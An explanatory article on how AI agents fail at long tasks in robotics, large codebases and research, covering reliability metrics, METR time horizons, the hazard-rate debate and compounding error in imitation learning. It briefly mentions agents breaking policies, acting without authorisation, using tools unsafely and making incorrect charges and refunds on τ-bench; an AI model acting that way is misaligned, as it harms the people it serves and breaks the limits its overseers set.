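# How AI agents fail in robotics, large codebases and scientific research

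## What the agents do in each setting, and what counts as a failure

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools or a robot, and observes the result. Developers have built agents that direct robots, write and maintain large programs, and take research projects from a question to a written paper. Researchers mostly study agents' mistakes on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method, and most of these tasks take minutes. They do not yet know whether agents fail in the same ways at longer, less tidy work, and the answer affects how far anyone can rely on benchmark scores when deciding what to hand over to an agent.

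### The agent loop

The loop is simplest in coding agents. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how it works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software around the model, called the scaffold, puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

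Suppose a user wants a large accounting program to export invoices as spreadsheets. The agent searches for the code that produces invoices, reads several files, runs the existing tests, writes the feature, runs the tests again, fixes what broke and commits the change. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence for a bug fix. The agent ends its turn with a closing message, which may be a single line because, as OpenAI points out, the main output is often the code on the user's machine. The loop stops when the model produces this message, whether or not the feature works.

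A robot that fetches things runs the same loop with slower tools. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration in which engineers connected the company's four-legged robot Spot to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that takes in images as well as text. They gave the model tools to go to a place, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it and put it down. One instruction was to make sure that all the shoes at the front door were on the shoe rack. The model requested a photograph, found a shoe in it and called the pick-up tool. Each tool returned a short report in words, such as that the robot had picked up the object or that it could not do so while its hand was full, and the model chose its next call accordingly. The model lacked small but important details about Spot's body, so the engineers had to write into the camera tool's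 description that the front cameras sit too low to show raised surfaces.

Like many current robots, Spot has two layers of software. The orchestrator is the language model that plans and picks the next step, and the executor is the controller that moves the body. In the shoe demonstration, the executor was Spot's existing software for walking and grasping. In other robots, it is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an orchestrator that gives such a model one plain-language instruction per step. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), which trains an orchestrator for mobile robots, treats vision-language-action models as executors for the planning agent, not as alternatives to it.

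The split makes failures harder to explain. A dropped cup may come from a bad plan or a bad grip, and the orchestrator gets information about the grip only from a camera or a tool's report. One way to tell the two causes apart is to swap the executor. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google tested its newer orchestrator with a real action model, with a simulated one, and with a person working the robot by remote control. A person should fumble few grips, so failures that remain under remote control are more likely to come from the plan.

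In research, an agent might be asked whether a small language model learns arithmetic faster when its training examples run from easy to hard. The agent would search for earlier papers, write a plan, code a training script, launch the training runs, read the results, decide which comparisons to report and draft the paper. It would use a coding agent's tools plus web search. Each stage depends on the one before. If the script shuffles the examples by mistake, the easy-to-hard version of the model and the version it is compared with both train on the same random order. The runs still finish and the plots look normal, so the paper reports that ordering makes no difference, even though the experiment never tested it. This is a silent failure, meaning that the output looks finished and correct despite the error.

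### What counts as a failure

The simplest rule judges a run (one attempt at one task) by its end state. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models steering a small wheeled robot, counts a run as a success only if it meets every acceptance criterion within the time allowed. This rule is easy to apply, and its results are easy to compare across models.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue for a wider definition of failure that includes the process as well as the result. Under their definition, an agent can fail despite reaching a correct result if it breaks a policy, acts without authorisation, uses a tool unsafely or relies on unsound reasoning. An agent that notices a gap in its own reasoning and stops to ask a person has behaved reliably, even though a rule that checks only the end state would mark the run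 as failed. The same run can therefore pass under one definition and fail under another, so failure rates computed under different definitions are not comparable. Pan and colleagues add that evidence holds only for the exact configuration that produced it, so a new model, prompt or tool requires new tests of whatever it affects.

Failure also comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no score needs a cutoff. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the maintainers of one code repository gave an agent's change 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before they could accept it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could accept it as it stood.

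A failure rate is not very informative without a failure profile, meaning which failures occur, how often, at what point in a task, how visible they are and how much harm they do. Two settings can have the same failure rate but different profiles, in which case their failures "differ in structure".

### Five properties that may matter

Benchmark designers simplify tasks for good practical reasons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the 50% time horizon (how long a skilled human takes on tasks that an agent completes half the time), lists how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent acts on it. The tasks also require much less background knowledge than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

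That list and the examples above suggest five properties that may distinguish the settings from short benchmark tasks and from one another. The table gives a hypothesis about each, and the evidence could overturn any of them.

| Property | Short benchmark task | Robot | Large codebase | Research project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast and how surely an error shows | At scoring, usually within minutes | In seconds if something falls; less surely if the job merely looks done | At once where a test covers it; otherwise weeks later or never | Perhaps only when someone repeats the work |
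| Whether an action can be undone | Yes, by a reset | Often not | Mostly, through version control, until the code touches live data | Files yes; spent time and published claims hardly |
| What serves as checker | A scoring program | Cameras, sensors, people nearby | Tests, automatic code checks, reviewers | Reviewers and replication |
| Whether the agent must live with its own earlier output | Rarely | Yes, wherever it has put things | Yes, each change becomes the base for the next | Yes, from the plan to the draft |
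| Whether the world moves while it thinks | No | Yes | Slowly, as colleagues edit the same code | Little |

In this table, the checker is whatever shows the agent or its user whether the work is right. A robot has to detect its own physical errors, even when they are obvious to anyone watching. Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest problems in robotics. In Google's own tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, where random guessing would reach 20%. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The announcement gives no sample size for either figure. The model can also work out its next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, which avoids pauses while the world around it keeps moving. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model plans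 tasks lasting several minutes, which is much shorter than a research project.

In scientific research, a checker can leave out much of the work. The time-horizon paper includes seven machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each, all scored by a number, such as the running time of a training script the agent must speed up. No comparable number exists for a whole research paper. The time-horizon paper also rates its tasks for "messiness" on 16 features common in real work but not in benchmarks, including novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

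Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. The relation was loose, with messiness accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Improvement over time looked similar on messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. These results give some support to the idea that such properties make work harder, but they don't show whether the properties change the kind of failure. A research paper is also messier than any task in the data, so a forecast for one would be an extrapolation.

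Some of the properties may make failure less likely. A codebase with good tests gives an agent feedback dozens of times in a run, while in many benchmark tasks the agent gets a result only at the end. Frequent feedback should help recovery, which means noticing and repairing an error before the task ends, so an error may be less likely to cause failure in some long tasks than in short ones.

### Reliability as distinct from average success

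An average success rate does not show how failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents, because the field has not agreed on what a failure is, which demands an agent will meet or which conditions a guarantee should cover. They instead offer working measures under four headings, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries.

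Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Its measures cover the outcome, the actions taken and the cost. Robustness is how well an agent's success rate holds up under perturbations, which are controlled changes to a test that leave the task the same. Rabanser and colleagues make tools fail, reformat data and reword instructions, then divide the success rate under perturbation by the ordinary success rate, capping the ratio at 1.

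Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every result is also perfectly calibrated if it is right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. The predictability measures therefore also include discrimination, the degree to which successes receive higher confidence than failures.

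Safety here means only that the severity of an agent's rule breaches is bounded. The score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe its breaches are on average, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 8% of tasks scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98, the same as one that commits a high-severity breach in 2% of tasks, though few users would call the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

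Outcome consistency has the most instructive formula. Run each of T tasks several times and let p be the share of successes on a given task. Then

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

with the sum taken over the tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the result is a coin toss. Take two agents that both succeed 80% of the time on ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and never the other two. Each solved task gives (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1, each unsolved task gives (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, and the score is 1. The other agent solves every task with probability 0.8, so each task gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and so does the average. A user of the consistent agent can learn which two tasks to keep away from it. A user of the other has to check everything.

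For any agent with 80% average success, the true consistency score lies between 0.36 and 1. At 95% success it cannot fall below 0.81, so consistency depends partly on accuracy, and an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent by definition. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this last point but reply that current agents are far from that level. They estimate p from only five runs per task, which makes the formula overstate the consistency of erratic agents. For the agent whose true score is 0.36, it returns about 0.49 on average, because chance makes results on some tasks look more consistent than they are.

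They applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA, with 165 questions, calls for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings under a set of rules. Overall reliability rose only slightly across about two years of releases, while accuracy improved much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

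Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most models handled injected faults well, but many still had trouble when an instruction was reworded. Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, improved noticeably in recent models. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not become better at distinguishing successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it became worse. Agents broke rules much less often on τ-bench, where the most common remaining violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

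The checker was unreliable in this study. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their results on the other 26. Predictability improved more than any other measure when they removed the flawed tasks. Some agents had looked overconfident because errors in the answer key caused their correct answers to be marked wrong.

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench involves a robot, a large codebase or a research project. GAIA agents may run code, but they are scored by comparing a short factual answer with a stored one. Each benchmark was run with a single scaffold, with a time limit per task of ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. GAIA's difficulty levels range from tasks of one or two steps to tasks of six or more. On harder tasks, costs became less predictable for most models, while outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others.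 Rabanser and colleagues leave open how errors accumulate over hours or days of work, and how far an agent's files and notes drift from the true state of its surroundings over that time.

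## Theory: how errors build up over a long task

In the simplest model of how errors accumulate, an agent must get every step of a task right, each step has the same chance of error, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of finishing the task is then the reliability per step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent with 99% reliability per step finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), while an agent with 99.9% reliability finishes about 90% of the time. A five-step test would barely separate these two agents, since they would score about 95% and 99.5%.

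### Adding recovery

The model so far treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that the 99% agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an error behind, and it finishes the 100-step task as often as the 99.9% agent does. In general, if e is the error rate per step, r the share of errors that the agent repairs and n the number of steps, then

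chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

The error rate and the share of errors that slip through, 1 − r, appear only as a product, so halving either has the same effect.

These numbers are examples, not measurements of a real agent. Real steps differ in difficulty, repairs take time and can introduce new errors, and one misread instruction can spoil fifty steps at once. Still, the formula shows why checking and undoing matter as much as skill. To repair an error, an agent has to notice it and then be able to reverse it, so r is the product of those two chances.

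A robot that slips on 1% of its steps, notices 95% of the slips and can reverse half of those has an r of 0.475, and it finishes 100 steps about 59% of the time. A coding agent with the same 1% error rate, and tests that catch 95% of its errors, can reverse almost anything through version control. If it can reverse everything, its r is 0.95 and it finishes about 95% of the time. In a part of the program with few tests, the same agent might still make errors on 1% of its steps but notice only a fifth of them. It would then finish about 45% of the time, less often than the robot, even though it could still reverse every error it noticed.

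### METR's 50% time horizon

Real work seldom divides into countable steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in a large collection, runs an agent on the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither horizon measures how long the agent runs.

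The fitted curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Within a year, the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection,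 which left little evidence of where its ability ends.

The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting for noise in them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

In September 2026, METR still warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also say in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology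 Review. The debate over how failure depends on task length has so far drawn on the older data.

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. The note also cites OpenAI's finding that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and METR has no explanation for the result. Human time is evidently a useful measure of difficulty for only some sets of tasks.

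### A constant hazard

A horizon gives one point on the curve of success rate against task length. The curve's shape depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The hazard could stay constant, fall as the agent settles into the work, or rise as small errors pile up. A user should watch the start of a task most closely if the hazard falls, and the late stages if it rises. If it rises, splitting the task into pieces and starting each one fresh might also help.

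Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the constant hazard, using METR's first 170 tasks. The derivation is short. Let λ be the chance of failure per minute of human time. Over a very short stretch dt, the chance of still being on track shrinks by a fraction λ·dt of its current value, so dS/dt = −λS. Every task starts on track, which means S(0) = 1, and the solution is S(t) = e^(−λt). At the 50% horizon h, S equals one half, so λ = ln 2 / h and

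S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Setting 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon, h. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third, given the noise.

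Ord judged that his curve fit the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he ran no formal comparison. He also tentatively concluded that agents recover poorly from mistakes, since a constant hazard is what one would expect if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. This inference is weak because a constant hazard does not show how many errors an agent repairs. In the earlier illustration, the agent that repairs nine errors in ten also has a constant hazard, only a lower one.

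People did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back and fixing failed subtasks. He added that the graph pools people of different ability, which could produce the same effect by itself. In a footnote that later became central to the dispute, he pointed out that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

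### A falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the shape κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model and for people. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no relation to model size.

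The table shows what these shapes imply for agents or people with the same 50% horizon. The percentages follow directly from the formula.

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | κ = 1 (constant) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower κ means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. At κ = 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 40 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant hazard.

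Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to that of humans, would have explained this, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models.

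Hamilton and Ord were both cautious about how much they could conclude from the fit. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one and found no clear winner: each fitted better for seven models, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data lie, but diverge at the extremes. Ord noted that the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Anyone who needs 99% reliability cannot infer the safe task length from a 50% horizon, whichever curve they prefer.

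Hamilton also warned that METR's data cannot be used to separate a task's length from its difficulty. A two-day task may be harder minute by minute than a two-hour one, or it may only be longer.

### Why a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (November 2026) argues that the falling curve cannot support the conclusion Ord and Hamilton drew from it. The curve compares separate tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow any one task from beginning to end.

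For example, suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. In each hour of human time, the agent has a 10% chance of failing on an easy task and a 90% chance on a hard one. These chances don't change as the task goes on, so the hazard within every task is constant. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds at 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. On three-hour tasks, its overall success rate is 36.5%.

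The overall figures make the agent appear steadier as it works because they combine easy and hard tasks. Half of all runs seem to fail in the first hour, 18% of the remainder in the second and 11% of what is left in the third. Nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones, so the average hazard falls towards the low hazard of easy tasks. Demographers have long known the same effect in mortality figures, where the frail die first and the survivors as a group seem to age more slowly than any one of them does.

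Zhao proves that if a Weibull curve with shape κ fits success across tasks, the hazard within each task could have any shape k from κ upwards, provided that difficulty varies among tasks in the right way. A fit of κ = 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within tasks. The same holds for METR's logistic curve when β is below 1. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, which would remain even if the curve were known perfectly. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, let difficulty vary, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the best models.

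### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent several times on the same task provides some of the missing information. In the example above, two runs at a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 1% of the time if it is hard, or 41% on average. Single runs on two-hour tasks succeed at the same rate because, with a constant hazard, two attempts at an hour's work carry the same total risk as one attempt at two hours' work.

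If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first. Completing two one-hour tasks would then be riskier than completing one two-hour task, so a single task with the same success rate as the pair would be longer than two hours. If the hazard rose, that matching task would be shorter than two hours. Zhao measures the gap between one hour and the matching task's length in doublings. With a Weibull hazard inside each task, the gap equals 1/k. A gap of exactly one doubling means the hazard is constant, a larger gap means it falls, and a smaller gap means it rises.

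An agent's runs at the same task tend to end the same way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs at a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that tasks must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four than for it to have a 50% chance in a single run. Under a constant hazard, they would have to be four times shorter.

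Zhao's own analysis covers two public releases of METR's results. The older has 41,629 runs on 170 tasks, and the newer has 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. They share some tasks and runs, so they are not independent tests. No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above one in any of the main analyses, as it would be if the hazard were clearly falling. This does not rule out a falling hazard.

For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the results lean towards a rising hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five such models lay below one. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. These figures use only pairs of runs that METR launched in separate batches. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for five strong models, and the intervals for three of them lay below one.

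The newer result, however, depends on which tasks are included. With all pairs of runs included, nine of ten intervals lay below one. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, and none of the six usable intervals did when he kept only the tasks whose human times METR had estimated. Smaller samples widen the intervals, which may explain part of this. Zhao also names two other possible causes, a changing mix of tasks and errors in the human times, but has not established either.

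These intervals support claims about agents only if several assumptions hold. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If a server fault ruins several runs launched together, their outcomes will match for reasons unrelated to the task, and this will look like a rising hazard. Zhao used runs from separate batches to guard against this, but a fault that persists across batches would still have the same effect. The intervals also assume that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun did not depend on both their difficulty and their length.

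A more doubtful assumption is that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, so that eight-hour tasks are no more varied, and no harder per minute, than eight-minute ones. The direction of the result also depends on METR's logistic curve correctly describing success across tasks. Zhao tried a version without that curve and got intervals too wide to be useful. He did not correct for the large number of intervals he examined.

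Even if all of this holds, using these numbers to describe what happens during a run requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer task of the same kind. This can't be checked with METR's data, which contain no task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a k above 1 means only that the risk on a given task grows faster than in proportion to the time a human needs for it. This could happen because errors compound as the agent works, or equally because long tasks pose harder problems from the first minute.

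Zhao is the paper's only author. He states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The central argument about mixtures doesn't depend on trusting that work, because the example with two kinds of task already contains it and Ord had raised the same point in a footnote. The argument is strong enough to justify withdrawing the claim that agents have been shown to grow steadier during a task. The evidence that they grow less steady is much weaker. To find out which happens, Zhao recommends experiments that run the same task at several lengths and plant errors on purpose. These could separate the effects of variation among tasks, recovery, and self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

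### Errors that carry a robot off course

The models so far treat a step or a task as either right or wrong, but errors in movement vary in size. An arm can be a millimetre off, and the outcome depends on whether that error then shrinks or grows.

Developers train many robot controllers by imitation learning. An expert, often a person working the robot by remote control, demonstrates a task, and the controller learns to choose the action that the expert chose in each situation. The controller never learns this perfectly, so it strays a little from the demonstrated path. It then faces situations that the demonstrations hardly cover, so its next action may be worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

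*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) traces the classic analysis to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, which showed that the damage from errors grows at most with the square of the task's length. If a controller on the expert's path picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and may never return to the path after an error, then an error at the first of T steps can spoil all T of them, an error at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. With ε = 0.001, that limit is about 5 steps in a task of 100 and about 20 in a task of 200. The square comes entirely from the lack of recovery, since a controller that recovered immediately from each error would spoil an average of 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer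 one.

The growth in error with task length can sometimes disappear when actions are discrete, such as moves in chess or words in a sentence. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that whether it disappears depends on the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. They used the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the penalties for each action in a demonstration add up to the penalty for the whole demonstration. Training therefore pushes the learner to reproduce complete sequences. If the distribution of its complete runs is within 2% of the expert's, imitation can add at most 2 percentage points to the failure rate, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. Language models are commonly trained on text with this loss.

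This reasoning requires a learner to pick exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is possible when actions are discrete. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint, a learner may come within a thousandth of a degree and still never match the expert exactly, so every step counts as an error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this gap has severe consequences.

The assumptions make the setting look easy. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that it takes similar actions in similar situations. The physical system is also smooth, and it is stable, so the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. The learner sees only demonstrations, does not know the system's dynamics, and cannot practise on the system or ask the expert questions. Its controller must also be simple, meaning that it is smooth,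 reacts only to the present state and, if it adds random noise, adds the same kind in every state.

Under these conditions, a learner can closely match the expert on the demonstrations and still fail badly in use on some families of tasks. No matter how the learner uses the data, each such family contains a task on which its error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the controller is.

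The proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations do not distinguish. The expert's way of correcting deviations in each world works there but would make deviations grow in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, because the system is stable when left alone, but it would not imitate the expert. Any simple controller the learner settles on to imitate the expert is unsafe in at least one of the worlds.

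### A drifting arm

In a made-up example, a robot arm carries a cup along a straight line, and small imperfections in its controller push it 0.1 mm to the left at every step. Without correction, 10% of any sideways deviation disappears at each step. The expert's corrections would remove another 15%, leaving 75%, so the arm would settle about 0.4 mm off the line.

The expert hardly ever strayed, though, so the demonstrations do not show which way a correction moves the arm. The learned controller gets the direction wrong and adds 15% to a deviation where it should remove 15%. After each step, 105% of the old deviation remains, plus another 0.1 mm. After 20 steps, the arm is 3.3 mm off the line, which is close enough for a wide shelf. It is 21 mm off after 50 steps and 26 cm off after 100. A controller that never corrected anything would have stayed within 1 mm.

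Simchowitz and colleagues found a similar result in a simulated system built from their proof. Controllers that acted randomly or did nothing started out worse than the learned controllers, but their errors did not accumulate, and they ended up better than every learned controller tested.

A test of 20 steps would have shown almost nothing wrong with this arm. A short benchmark could therefore underestimate how often errors compound in movement, or miss this kind of failure entirely. The theorem establishes only that bad cases exist among well-behaved systems, not how often real arms behave this way. The problem is worse for systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some of these, the error must grow exponentially for any learner that has only the expert's demonstrations. But if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path,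 even plain imitation keeps the error in check.

### Acting in chunks and showing recoveries

Robot engineers already use two techniques that help limit the build-up of errors: action chunking and exploratory data collection. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why they work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In action chunking, the controller observes the situation once, plans a short sequence of actions and carries it out without observing again. If the system is stable when left alone, this can work better than correcting at every step, because a deviation has time to die away between observations and a controller that corrects in the wrong direction has fewer chances to amplify it.

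Suppose the drifting arm's controller plans eight steps at a time. It predicts the arm's motion as if its corrections worked as they did for the expert, so it predicts that any deviation will shrink by a quarter per step and plans smaller and smaller corrections. The actual corrections push the arm the wrong way, but they soon become small, while the arm's own stability counteracts the deviation at every step. After eight steps, the deviation is 76% of its original size. With a fresh correction at every step, it would have grown to 148%. Even with the steady 0.1 mm push, the arm never strays more than 3 mm when the controller plans in eight-step chunks, however long the task. Two-step chunks would be too short, since a deviation would still grow by about 6% over each chunk.

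Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not grow with the length of the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot must carry them out. The guarantee does not cover a robot that plans eight actions and replans after the first. In their simulated tool-hanging test with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate.

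Many robot arms meet the stability condition. They take commands for the position of the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there, so the system the learner controls is stable. During a chunk, however, the robot takes no new observations, so it cannot respond to a sliding cup or a person reaching across the table until the chunk ends.

For systems that are not stable when left alone, Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected. In some demonstrations, they add small random disturbances to each of the expert's actions, so the expert has to keep returning to the path and the recordings show how to recover. The recordings keep the action the expert intended, without the disturbance, so that the controller does not learn the noise. The remaining demonstrations are undisturbed, because the noisy ones alone would teach a slightly displaced path.

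An older approach, DAgger, lets the learner act, then asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. This requires the expert's help in every round, while adding noise requires only one round of recording. On a simulated running robot, enough noise did about as well as the methods that need repeated expert help. However, the analysis assumes smooth dynamics, which is a hard assumption to meet when a hand closes around a cup, because the forces jump on contact.

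Both techniques fit the recovery arithmetic. Chunking relies more on the physics of the arm to correct errors, and noisy demonstrations teach the controller to correct them itself, but neither would help once the arm has dropped the cup.

### Why the theorems do not carry over to coding agents

The exponential result does not apply directly to coding agents. They produce text, which is discrete, so the result for discrete actions is the closer match. Their prompt also contains earlier commands and results, whereas the theorem concerns controllers that react only to the present state. Finally, the theorem measures failure by distance from an expert's path, but a program can differ from an expert's in every line and still work.

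How the agents learn matters just as much. The theorems describe a learner that has only demonstrations, but developers also train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. This training exposes the model to the consequences of its own mistakes, which imitation alone never does. While working, the model can also run tests and restore an earlier version, so it has many of the chances to recover that the analyses of imitation leave out.

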